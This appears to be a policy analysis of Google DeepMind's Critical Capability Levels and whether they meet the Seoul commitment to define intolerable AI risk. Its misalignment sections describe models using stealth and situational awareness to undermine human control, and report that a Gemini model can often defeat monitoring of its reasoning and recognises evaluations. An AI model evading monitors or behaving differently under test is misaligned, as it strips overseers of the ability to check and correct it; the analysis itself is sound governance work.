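# Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and the Seoul commitment to define intolerable risk

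## What Seoul commitment II asks and how Google answers it

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary pledges about the most capable general-purpose AI models. Sixteen companies, including Google, made them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. Under the second pledge (Seoul commitment II), each company sets thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Google's candidates for these thresholds are the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) in its Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, uses the Framework to look for dangerous abilities in its models and decide what protections they need.

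The UK government's press release from the day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind", alongside Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. More companies signed later, and the government added their names to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. The original signatories were all to publish a safety framework, including thresholds, before the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025.

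### The parts of commitment II

The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, packs six demands into one paragraph. A signatory is to:

1. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation;
2. assess whether a model has breached them, and monitor how close it is to doing so;
3. define them with input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate";
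4. align them with relevant international agreements to which its home government is party;
5. explain how it decided on them;
6. give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk.

The commitment uses "will" for the first two and "should" for the other four. The difference matters a little, since a company that skipped the examples could say it had ignored a recommendation without breaking a promise. "Home government" means the government of the country where the company is headquartered. For Google that is the United States, even though DeepMind was founded in London and the British government co-wrote the announcement.

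The text doesn't define "severe" or "intolerable". Each company sets its own thresholds, after whatever consultation it thinks appropriate. In the UK government's press release, Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing non-profit METR, welcomed the commitment, which she reasonably took to be about "red lines" beyond which development without adequate mitigation would be unacceptably dangerous. According to a closing note in AGORA's copy, a company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place, deployment contexts or other risk factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. The third and fourth commitments, on mitigation and on holding a model back, refer to the same thresholds.

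### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A company can state its limit as a capability threshold or a risk threshold, which are different kinds of limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Google belongs, defined both in its May 2025 *Issue Brief* on biological threats. A capability threshold identifies specific abilities that may pose unacceptable risk to society if not effectively mitigated. A risk threshold sets an unacceptable level of risk in numbers, such as the likelihood or severity of an outcome.

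Suppose, with invented figures, that a company tests whether a model helps beginners carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. The model reaches the company's capability threshold if 40 per cent of beginners succeed with its help, and in the test 45 per cent do. The company also sets a risk threshold, accepting an added chance of at most 1 in 1,000 per year that someone uses the model to commit a mass-casualty attack. It estimates that 50 people a year would ask the model for help with such an attack, and that the help would raise each one's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. The added risk is then about 50 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 200 per year, which is five times the risk threshold. The company then adds filters and account checks that stop nine out of ten of these people, which reduces the added risk to 1 in 2,000 per year, below the threshold.

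The model is still over the capability threshold because the filters don't change its underlying capabilities. If the number of would-be attackers rose tenfold, it would exceed the risk threshold again, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

The 45 comes from a repeatable experiment, but the 50 attackers and the 1 in 10,000 are guesses, and a company that wanted to stay under its risk threshold could guess low. The Frontier Model Forum describes roughly this trade-off, in which risk thresholds measure what people care about but are hard to apply reliably, while capability thresholds are easier to measure but less direct. Its brief also covers compute thresholds, which limit the processing power used in training. Processing power is easy to measure but a poor proxy for danger. The brief's fourth type, outcome-based thresholds, starts from a threat scenario and is based on how much the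 model would help someone bring it about.

Commitment II permits any of these. A capability threshold marks the point at which a model would be dangerous without safeguards. A company that uses one must judge separately whether its safeguards are good enough, because adding filters does not change the measured capability. The Forum's members seem to give their own biological threshold a similarly limited role. According to the brief, its main use is to inform decisions about further risk assessment and safeguards, since information alone may not get an attacker past the practical obstacles to building a weapon.

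### The vocabulary of the Framework

Google published version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called it exploratory and hoped to have it fully implemented by early 2025. Google very likely knew when it published version 1.0 what it was about to sign, but the document does not mention Seoul. In it, Google credits its approach to the discussion of "responsible capability scaling", the idea that developers should tie stronger protections to more dangerous capabilities, and thanks METR for expertise on the subject.

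Google DeepMind has since published three more versions, and the latest it lists is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a CCL as a capability level at which, without mitigation, a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, Google traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then works out the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow them. The paths fall into four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and machine-learning research together with misalignment, where a model could speed up AI development beyond society's ability to manage it, or could undermine human control. Version 3.1 also has a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for risks of significant but not severe harm.

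Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning evaluations", which are tests of dangerous abilities built around particular threat scenarios. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. A model that reaches this threshold may reach the CCL before the next full assessment, so Google examines how close the model is and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of mitigations, but if Google judges that the model is still far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable, the plan may be to update the alert threshold.

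When a model reaches a CCL, Google applies security mitigations, which protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft or tampering. It grades these mitigations by security levels that follow a scale from the research organisation RAND. It also applies deployment mitigations, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and verifying users. To argue that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after these mitigations, is low enough, Google's staff write a safety case. Google DeepMind defines this as an assessable argument showing how severe risks tied to a CCL "have been reduced to an acceptable level". A governance body inside the company reviews the argument before external release. Google uses the safety case to make the second judgement that capability thresholds leave open.

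### Google's documents against the text

Of the six demands, Google most clearly meets the second, which is to monitor whether a threshold has been breached or is close to being breached. Its early warning evaluations and alert thresholds exist for this purpose. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines model size, data, algorithms and processing power) and after every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.1 has no fixed interval. Google now ties the full assessment to the first external release of a new frontier model and repeats it for later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier verdict. It may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. The Framework gives no values for the alert thresholds, so an outsider cannot check them from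 the Framework alone.

The Seoul and Google definitions of a threshold are similar. Both concern severe harm and describe the risk without mitigation. But the Seoul definition refers to risk that would be *intolerable*, and Google's to risk that may be *heightened*. Most people could still tolerate some heightened risks. Google's procedure narrows this difference somewhat. Under version 3.1, Google treats a model below every CCL and TCL as posing acceptable risk, and a model above a CCL as acceptable to release only after judging its safeguards adequate. Google would therefore seem to consider releasing such a model without safeguards unacceptable, which is close to what commitment II requires. This is the strongest argument for treating CCLs as Google's answer to the commitment, but it relies on an inference from the procedure.

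There is little evidence of outside input. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the post announcing version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind reported working with experts in industry, academia and government on the risks, tests and mitigations. The post also says that choosing the right capability thresholds will require input from broader society, including governments. This is odd, because the thresholds were due a week later and were supposed to have had such input already. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) again mentions collaboration with government experts, this time for version 3.0. None of these documents identifies a government that commented on a CCL or describes what changed as a result. Google does aim to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to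 public safety, which is useful but doesn't give governments a say in where the thresholds are set.

Version 3.1 of Google's Framework cites no international agreements, so there is even less evidence that it aligns with them. The Framework does cover two concerns that governments raised at the same summit. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, a statement there singled out models that could evade human oversight or help non-state actors develop chemical or biological weapons. This overlap is weak evidence of alignment, since nearly every company's framework covers biological weapons.

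Google partly meets the fifth demand, for an explanation. It has published its general method, which is to look for the minimal capabilities a model would need along paths to harm. Version 1.0 also gave a short rationale for each CCL, explaining why that ability would be dangerous. In versions 2.0 and 3.1, the rationale for each CCL chiefly supports the recommended security level, and explains less about why Google set the capability threshold where it did. Version 2.0, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), acknowledges that Google chose its CCLs to be conservative and that it was unclear how far they might translate into real-world harm.

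Google's best specific examples are in the footnotes of version 2.0. They include an attack with a self-replicating biological agent, the deletion of critical information, and large-scale effects on critical national infrastructure. Google offers them as illustrations of what its CCLs cover and does not call any of them intolerable. The current version, 3.1, drops these footnotes and refers instead to "reference scenarios" that it does not describe and to harm at "severe scale", which its glossary does not define. It therefore meets the demand for specific examples less well than version 2.0, which Google published for Paris.

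### What Google has claimed about Seoul

Google met the deadline. Version 1.0 was already public when the company signed, and version 2.0 came out in the week before the Paris summit, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted. The post that accompanied version 2.0 is the closest Google has come to connecting its Framework with the commitments. In it, Google DeepMind called the commitments an important step towards common standards and hoped that the updated Framework "contributes further to that progress", but did not single out commitment II.

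Google made its plainest claim of compliance in August 2025, after sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The campaign group PauseAI published the letter. Google had made the model available in March without a model card, the document that reports how a developer built and tested a model, and released a six-page card three weeks later. Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune, in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that a spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked its models. The dispute was about reporting and external testing, and nobody in it raised thresholds, so the reply is poor evidence that Google believes its CCLs satisfy commitment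 II, although it presumably does.

*Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (Google DeepMind, April 2026) refers to "our Frontier AI Safety Commitments" as the background to planned research with the Korean AI Safety Institute, but again does not mention thresholds.

No public Google document appears to name the CCLs as the thresholds that commitment II calls for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) makes part of that connection. Its December 2025 edition treats the Framework as one of twelve published policies of the kind that companies promised at Seoul, and counts Google among the nine developers whose policies contain capability thresholds.

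## How Google's capability thresholds changed from 2024 to 2026

Google has revised the Framework three times since it signed the Seoul commitments, and it changed the thresholds each time. All four versions contain seven thresholds, though not always the same ones. Two of the seven in version 3.0 were only illustrations. In version 3.1, two are in the lower tier of TCLs, leaving five CCLs.

Version 3.1 still appears to be current. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found on 23 September 2026 that it was the newest edition Google DeepMind listed. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed a new model against both CCLs and TCLs. The report's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, uses the threshold names from version 3.1. In it, Google said it could not rule out that the model, without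 mitigations, was approaching the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats) and one of the TCLs.

The table gives the substance of each threshold. "R&D" is research and development.

| Threshold | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, later CBRN | (a) Significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biothreats; (b) significantly enables an expert to develop novel ones | Significantly assists a low-resourced actor, with a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | Gives low to medium resourced actors uplift, with "additional expected harm at severe scale" | CCL as in 3.0; new TCL for the same actors and "significant but not severe harm" |
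| Cyber: automation | Can fully automate opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations | Can "drastically reduce the cost" of end-to-end attacks on such organisations | None | None |
| Cyber: assistance | Enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks | Significantly assists high-impact attacks, cutting costs by "an order of magnitude or more" | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" for additional expected harm at severe scale | As in 3.0 |
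| AI R&D: acceleration | Could significantly accelerate research at a leading lab, e.g. algorithmic progress "by 3X", or do the same for other groups | "Can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "Has been used" to do so, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | As in 3.0 |
| AI R&D: automation | Could fully automate AI R&D "at a fraction of human labor costs" | Can fully automate AI R&D "at a competitive cost" | Can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" improving AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | As in 3.0 |
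| Autonomy | Can acquire resources by itself and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware | None | None | None |
| Misalignment: level 1 | None | Has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without mitigations, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | Same wording, as an illustration | Nearly the same wording, as a TCL |
| Misalignment: level 2 | None | Google cannot detect or rule out that risk even while monitoring the model's outputs | Same wording, as an illustration | None |
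| Harmful manipulation | None | None | Can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, with additional expected harm at severe scale | As in 3.0 |
| Recommended security level | Not tied to any CCL | 2 for CBRN and cyber; 3 and 4 for AI R&D | 2 for CBRN, cyber and manipulation; 3 and 4 for AI R&D | 2+ for CBRN, cyber and manipulation; 3 and 4 for AI R&D |

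### Biological and CBRN threats

The two biological levels in version 1.0 addressed different dangers. Google DeepMind reasoned that amateurs lacked the knowledge to use many known biothreats, so a model that supplied it would increase the number of possible attackers. It worried that experts, who already had this knowledge, could use a model to enhance one of the very few agents capable of exceptional harm or to discover a comparable one.

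In version 2.0 Google replaced both levels with one and extended it to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had listed these as candidates in version 1.0 because it already tested its models for them. A model would reach the new level if it substantially increased a low-resourced actor's ability to cause a "mass casualty event", compared with using no generative AI. This term is more precise than the "severe harm" of version 1.0. Google gave no number of deaths, but a reader can at least judge whether a given attack would qualify.

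The same revision covered fewer experts, and Google did not say why. Version 1.0 had covered a well-funded laboratory designing a new pathogen, but the revision would not, because such a laboratory is not a low-resourced actor. A microbiologist working alone on a small budget might still count as one.

Version 3.0 brought some of these groups back by covering "low to medium resourced actors". It also replaced the mass casualty event with "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is harder to apply. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. If a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, the additional expected harm is ten deaths. Whether the model has reached the CCL depends on whether "severe scale" refers to the ten deaths or the 10,000, which is unclear.

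Flynn and colleagues gave a general reason for the rewording in version 3.0, writing that Google had "sharpened" its CCL definitions to identify the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation. "Sharpened" is a fair description if it means that Google wanted to reserve the CCLs for the worst cases, but it describes the measurements poorly because the new definitions are harder to test against than the old ones.

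Version 3.1 widened coverage again with the TCL, which applies when a model gives the same actors enough help to create a "material risk" of CBRN attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm. In an April 2026 addition to their post, Flynn and colleagues explained that the new tier would help Google find and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. Unlike an alert threshold, a TCL marks a risk that Google considers worth mitigating in itself.

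Google has not explained where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research centre GovAI, notes that the CBRN TCL and CCL differ only in whether they refer to significant or severe harm. Rijo noticed that the list of changes refers to "CBRN TCLs" in the plural, while the Framework defines only one, so there is some doubt about how many Google intended.

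### Cyber attacks

Version 1.0 had one level for a model that could attack weakly defended organisations by itself and another for a model that could help an amateur attack well-defended ones. In version 2.0, Google kept both levels but redefined them in terms of the cost of an attack.

Version 1.0's threshold for automated attacks required full automation. A later version asked instead whether a model could "drastically reduce the cost" of attacks, and gave full automation as one example. The threshold now also covers models that still need some human help, but it is vaguer, because people can disagree about what counts as drastic.

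The second level became much more precise. A model would reach it by reducing the overall cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks at least tenfold, compared with what attackers would need using 2024 AI tools. In a hypothetical case, if an attack on a power grid would have cost $1 million with those tools, the model would have to bring it down to $100,000. Such costs are difficult to estimate, but different teams of testers would at least be estimating the same quantity. The level also no longer applied only to amateurs. Google DeepMind was now concerned that fairly well-resourced attackers could strike government bodies and critical infrastructure more often if each attack cost them less.

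Version 3.0 dropped the tenfold figure after seven months. Under that version, a model reaches the single remaining cyber level if it gives "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Uplift is sufficient when it produces that harm, so "sufficient" adds nothing a tester could measure.

But one change in version 3.0 should make the threshold easier to reach. Google DeepMind now measures additional harm against a world without generative AI, whereas version 2.0 used 2024 AI tools as the baseline. Help that those tools already gave attackers therefore counts towards the threshold. Google's announcement of version 3.0 does not mention this change, and without a figure for the uplift it is hard to tell how much difference it makes.

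Google also dropped the level for automated attacks on weakly defended organisations. It gave no specific reason, but the omission fits its aim of reserving CCLs for critical threats. In version 2.0 it had noted that individuals with limited expertise could carry out such attacks without a model's help. Still, thousands of simple attacks on small businesses and clinics could do a lot of damage, and under the current wording they count only if they are high-impact and cause harm at severe scale. They would fit naturally under a TCL, but version 3.1 has none for cyber risks. Google DeepMind says it may add TCLs for other risks.

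### AI research and development

Version 2.0 changed the example in the acceleration threshold from 3x to 2x, but this did not necessarily make the threshold stricter, because the two numbers measure different things. The first was the pace of *algorithmic* progress, meaning improvements in the methods used to build models. The second was the pace of AI progress as a whole, which also depends on computing power. If algorithms and computing power each contribute half of all progress, tripling the algorithmic half gives 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so progress as a whole doubles and both examples describe the same model. With a different split, they would describe different models. Google did not explain the change or define "AI progress".

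Version 2.0 was nonetheless more precise in one respect, because it named a baseline, the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 has neither the number nor the dates, so "historical rates" could mean the rates of those same years or of whatever years came before the assessment. If the rate of progress rose by 25 per cent a year, it would double in a little over three years. The doubling would be obvious against the 2020–2024 baseline, but comparing each year only with the one before might never show a substantial acceleration.

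The change from "can or has been used" to "has been used" probably matters more. Under version 2.0, a model could reach the CCL if tests showed it could accelerate AI development, but version 3.0 requires that the acceleration has already happened. A powerful new model that nobody has yet used for AI research therefore cannot meet the definition, even if someone steals it on its first day. This narrows coverage before harm begins, when a threshold is most useful.

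Google's case for relying on its own experience is reasonable, within limits. For other risks, outsiders may work harder than Google's testers to draw out a dangerous ability, so the tests have to be conservative. Google DeepMind does not expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it can look at how much its models have sped up its own work. It may also base the alert threshold on that evidence. An early enough alert would make up for much of what was lost when the word "can" was dropped, but only if Google acts on it before the acceleration arrives.

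Google took this approach with Gemini 4 Argon, carrying out a "holistic assessment" of its internal AI research alongside the CCL assessment. The company found no significant end-to-end acceleration of that research, although models were automating some parts of the work with humans still involved.

The cost condition in the automation threshold has become easier to meet. A model had to replace human researchers at a fraction of their cost in version 1.0, at a competitive cost in version 2.0 and at approximately comparable cost in version 3.0. Google also replaced the "AI R&D pipeline", which it had never defined, with the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities. Google can check the new wording against its actual teams and budgets, so the threshold is more precise for Google, though not for anyone outside the company. "Any" presumably means that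 the model could replace whichever team one picked, but it could also mean that replacing a single team is enough, which would be much easier to meet.

Google also changed its view of what could go wrong at these levels. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 treated AI research as a misuse problem, in which a malicious actor uses a model to build other powerful models. In version 3.0, Flynn and colleagues added that a model at these levels might act in ways nobody directed, and that developers would probably use it in their own research. Google therefore extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use. Version 3.1 changed this to "high-risk" internal use, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research, so the reviews now cover small but dangerous projects.

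### Autonomy and misalignment

The autonomy level in version 1.0 described behavior a tester could set up and watch. The model would obtain money or other resources, rent hardware and keep copies of itself running. Google removed this level in version 2.0. Google DeepMind explained that its new misalignment section covered most of the advanced risk, and that under its threat models, misuse required no extra deployment mitigations and only ordinary security at RAND level 2.

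The replacement covers "instrumental reasoning", a model's capacity to work out how to reach a goal, including by deceiving the people who oversee it. Level 1 requires situational awareness (the ability to discover and use details of its own deployment) and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight). A model that was good at renting servers and copying itself but wasn't stealthy would have reached the old threshold but not the new one. The revision therefore added deception, which Google DeepMind had named in version 1.0 as a subject for later work, and removed self-replication as a separate trigger.

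The change also made the threshold less precise. A model reaches Level 1 when Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. This is cautious, because a model can reach the level even if Google is uncertain about the danger. But the result depends on how much proof Google's staff demand, so two careful teams could study the same model and disagree.

In version 3.0 Google kept both levels but weakened them considerably. It called them "illustrative" because the approach was so new, and set no explicit rules for accepting risk at either level. Google had called automated monitoring of a model's reasoning "an effective mitigation" for Level 1 in version 2.0, but now called it "one possible mitigation". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published two months later, lists four risk domains and mentions misalignment separately, as an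 exploratory approach.

Version 3.1 restored some of that force. Level 1 became the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, and a model that reaches it now undergoes periodic assessments of the remaining misalignment risk, including from high-risk use inside Google. In version 2.0 the same ability was a CCL, which by definition meant a risk of severe harm, whereas Google now classes the potential harm as significant but not severe. Google DeepMind describes this as a tiered approach, in which misalignment risks may begin at the TCL and become severe at the AI research CCLs.

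Level 2 has no counterpart in that scheme. It applied to a model that might undermine human control even while Google monitored its outputs. In its list of changes, Google says it folded misalignment into the AI research domain, but does not mention that one of the two levels disappeared. A model that could evade monitoring, but had not accelerated AI research and could not automate it, would now reach only the TCL.

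This case may not be far off. thezvi reads the October 2026 report as showing that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, although doing so worsens its performance on hard tasks. This doesn't show the model would have reached Level 2, which also required a risk to human control that Google could not rule out. But the behavior is close enough to Level 2's description that Google should have explained why it no longer wanted the threshold.

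### Harmful manipulation

In version 3.0, Google added manipulation, the only wholly new misuse domain since 2024. Flynn and colleagues said the manipulation CCL put into practice Google's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. The CCL extended coverage to models that could cause large-scale harm through persuasion, without any weapon or cyber attack.

The harmful manipulation CCL is probably the hardest of the current CCLs to apply. To reach it, a model has to change people's beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in "identified high stakes contexts", but Google does not specify in the Framework which contexts it has identified or how large a change counts as substantial. Google labels the level exploratory because research into manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. Version 3.1 changed only the security recommended for this level.

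### Security levels and the testing schedule

Version 1.0 had its own security scale from 0 to 4, but Google did not assign any of its levels to a CCL and promised to do so later. Google made the assignments in version 2.0, using RAND's scale. Google DeepMind said they would show where theft of a model's weights was most dangerous. It recommended the highest security levels for AI research capabilities because their uncontrolled spread could overwhelm society's ability to adapt.

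Version 2.0 recommended RAND level 2 for CBRN and cyber. That looks surprisingly low beside version 1.0, where even the first step above industry standard corresponded to roughly RAND level 3. The comparison is uncertain because version 1.0 used an earlier RAND working paper and version 2.0 used the later report. Google DeepMind argued that low-resourced actors were unlikely to steal a model, and that better cyber defence might offset some of the harm from a stolen one.

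Version 3.1 raised the recommendation for the three misuse CCLs to "Security Level 2+", to protect against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. Possible additions include teams dedicated to insider risk, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and 24-hour incident response. The recommendations for AI research stayed at levels 3 and 4, with the caveat that the whole industry must adopt level 4.

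The framework became more specific about security but less specific about testing. Version 1.0 had a fixed testing schedule, which also determined the size of the safety margin, because Google DeepMind wanted a model to trigger the early warning before it came within one testing interval of a CCL. Version 2.0 replaced the schedule with an intention to test "regularly", and version 3.0 tied assessments to releases and meaningful gains in ability. The current alert thresholds do not have to be a minimum distance from the CCLs, and Google has not said why it dropped the fixed margin.

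## Whether these thresholds mark intolerable risk

Google first decides whether a model has reached a CCL, and then whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. It has published a threshold for the first decision but only a list of considerations for the second. The argument that CCLs satisfy commitment II depends on taking the two decisions together, and the objection is that the second has no stated limit.

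### The case that they do

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) defines a CCL using the phrase "absent mitigation measures", which mirrors "unless adequately mitigated" in commitment II. Under either wording, a model can cross the threshold and still be fit for release once the company has put mitigations in place.

Governments at Seoul thought about thresholds in much the same way. According to the UK government's press release from the end of the summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including agreement on when model capabilities could pose "severe risks" without appropriate mitigations. This is nearly how a CCL is defined, so it is hard to fault Google for interpreting the companies' pledge as the governments interpreted their own.

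Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) then added explicit criteria for accepting risk. The risk from a model that reaches a misuse CCL was acceptable "if, for example", safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm to an appropriate level and the weights were secure enough. The words "for example" left room to accept a model on other grounds. Version 3.1 drops them, which makes it easier to infer that Google would consider the risk intolerable if a model did not meet the conditions.

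METR noted in March 2025 that there was no consensus or clear framework for deciding what level of risk is acceptable, so companies had no agreed basis for setting the numerical limit a critic might want. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives part of the reason. Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from how frequently components have failed, while AI developers have no comparable record and rely mostly on qualitative judgement. A company that published a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year would have little evidence that it was meeting that limit. Commitment II lets each company choose its own thresholds, and Google based its thresholds on model capabilities, which it can test.

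### Whether a capability threshold can do the work of a risk threshold

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two types of threshold that developers use in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" marks abilities that could enable extreme harm without safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" determines whether a developer can safely release such a model or train it further once safeguards are in place. The Forum lists Google's CCLs under the first type. For the second, it gives examples from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, but none from Google. The Forum's report came out three months before version 3.0, so the omission is partly out of date.

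Google's acceptance criteria address this gap but do little to fill it. Google accepts a model when its residual risk is at an "acceptable level", but does not say what that level is. According to the glossary in version 3.1, the CCLs and TCLs determine the acceptable levels. But those thresholds describe what a model can do before mitigation and do not specify a level of residual risk, so the definition is circular.

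The other Seoul commitments make the problem worse. Companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep its risks below their thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The fifth commitment, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, also refers to additional mitigations "to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". If a CCL were such a threshold, Google could never release a model that had reached one, because filters don't lower its capabilities. Google plainly doesn't intend that, and commitment II doesn't require it. To apply these pledges, Google needs a limit on residual risk, which it leaves unspecified.

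Google came closer to stating a risk threshold in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, which included a scale of deployment safeguards. At level 2, the safeguards had to aim at keeping the number of incidents "below a prespecified amount". Google would release the model only after a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, had helped to show that the safeguards met the target. If the target were two incidents a year and testing suggested five, Google would delay the release. But Google never published a target or assigned these safeguard levels to CCLs, and in version 2.0 it kept the safety case but dropped the prespecified amount. The lack of consensus on acceptable risk is therefore a weaker excuse than it first seems, since Google could set and publish its own targets without waiting for other companies to agree.

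Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory labels its limits more directly than Google does. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses models against "red lines", which it describes as intolerable thresholds, and "yellow lines", which are early warning indicators. The labels don't make the thresholds easier to measure, but readers can see which limits the laboratory considers intolerable, whereas Google's readers have to infer this.

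### Whether an outsider could tell

The glossary in version 3.1 defines more than twenty terms, but not "severe" harm or an "acceptable" level of risk. Leaving "severe" undefined is hard to excuse because usable definitions exist. The Frontier Model Forum describes catastrophic potential as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It also cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. Google could have adopted either standard for severity without estimating any probabilities.

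An acceptable level is harder to define. Google concedes in version 3.1 that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and says that mitigations should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Suppose tests show that attackers get past a model's cyber filters once in every 200 attempts. Under the Framework, one reviewer could accept this because Google would ban most attackers long before they succeeded, and another could reject it because attackers can open new accounts cheaply.

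It is also unclear who makes the decision. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) named three internal councils that might approve a response plan, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. Version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". It has a new section on governance, but the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and notes that the Framework still relies on internal judgement.

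Google's reports on individual models give outsiders more information. The report on Gemini 4 Argon has 217 pages, and its table of contents lists independent external testing for CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation. The blogger thezvi welcomed the length but often could not tell what the scores meant. He also found that Argon was much more aware than earlier models of when it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, although the evidence on how much this affected Argon's results was mixed.

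Commitment II requires that someone be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but it doesn't say outsiders must be able to. Google's staff presumably can, using definitions and test criteria that aren't in the Framework. That may satisfy the commitment as worded, but outsiders largely have to trust Google's verdicts.

### What crossing a CCL obliges Google to do

Google has weakened its rule on halting work while extending its rule on approving releases.

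| Version | If safeguards are not ready | What must happen before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Google "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols | Google applies appropriate deployment mitigations |
| 2.0 | The response plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold | A governance body approves the safety case before general availability |
| 3.0 | No clause on halting | The same approval, before any external deployment; for AI research CCLs, also before large-scale internal deployment |
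| 3.1 | No clause on halting | Approval of the residual risk, including a safety case for a CCL, before external deployment; for AI research CCLs, also before high-risk internal deployment |

The promise in version 1.0 was weaker than it looks, because Google could respond with additional protocols, such as more precise early warning tests, instead of stopping. Still, those protocols had to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security. The "may" in version 2.0 committed Google to nothing. In March 2025 METR nevertheless counted version 2.0 among the eight policies with conditions for halting deployment and the seven with conditions for halting development. This was generous, and it would be hard to defend counting version 3.1 among the policies with conditions for halting development.

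The approval rule constrains deployment. Version 2.0 required approval only for general availability, meaning public release for production use without significant restrictions, so Google could have run a large restricted preview without approval. Since version 3.0, the rule has covered all external deployments. If the reviewers find the residual risk unacceptable, Google's rules forbid the release, which amounts to a hold on deployment, although no clause uses that term.

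For misuse CCLs, Google requires adequate deployment mitigations only before external deployment. For AI research CCLs, it also requires them before high-risk internal deployment. It exempts further development in both cases. The exemption makes some sense for misuse, because a filter that stops malicious customers is useless until a model has customers, and Google argues that background checks and access restrictions adequately address the risk from its own staff. But the exemption also allows Google to keep training a model to be more capable even if it fails to find adequate safeguards for it.

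Google accepts further development of a model above a CCL only if the weights have the recommended level of protection or if Google "otherwise" judges their security adequate. Poor security could therefore, in principle, stop a training run. But Google can judge security adequate because it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. A condition this flexible seems unlikely to stop development.

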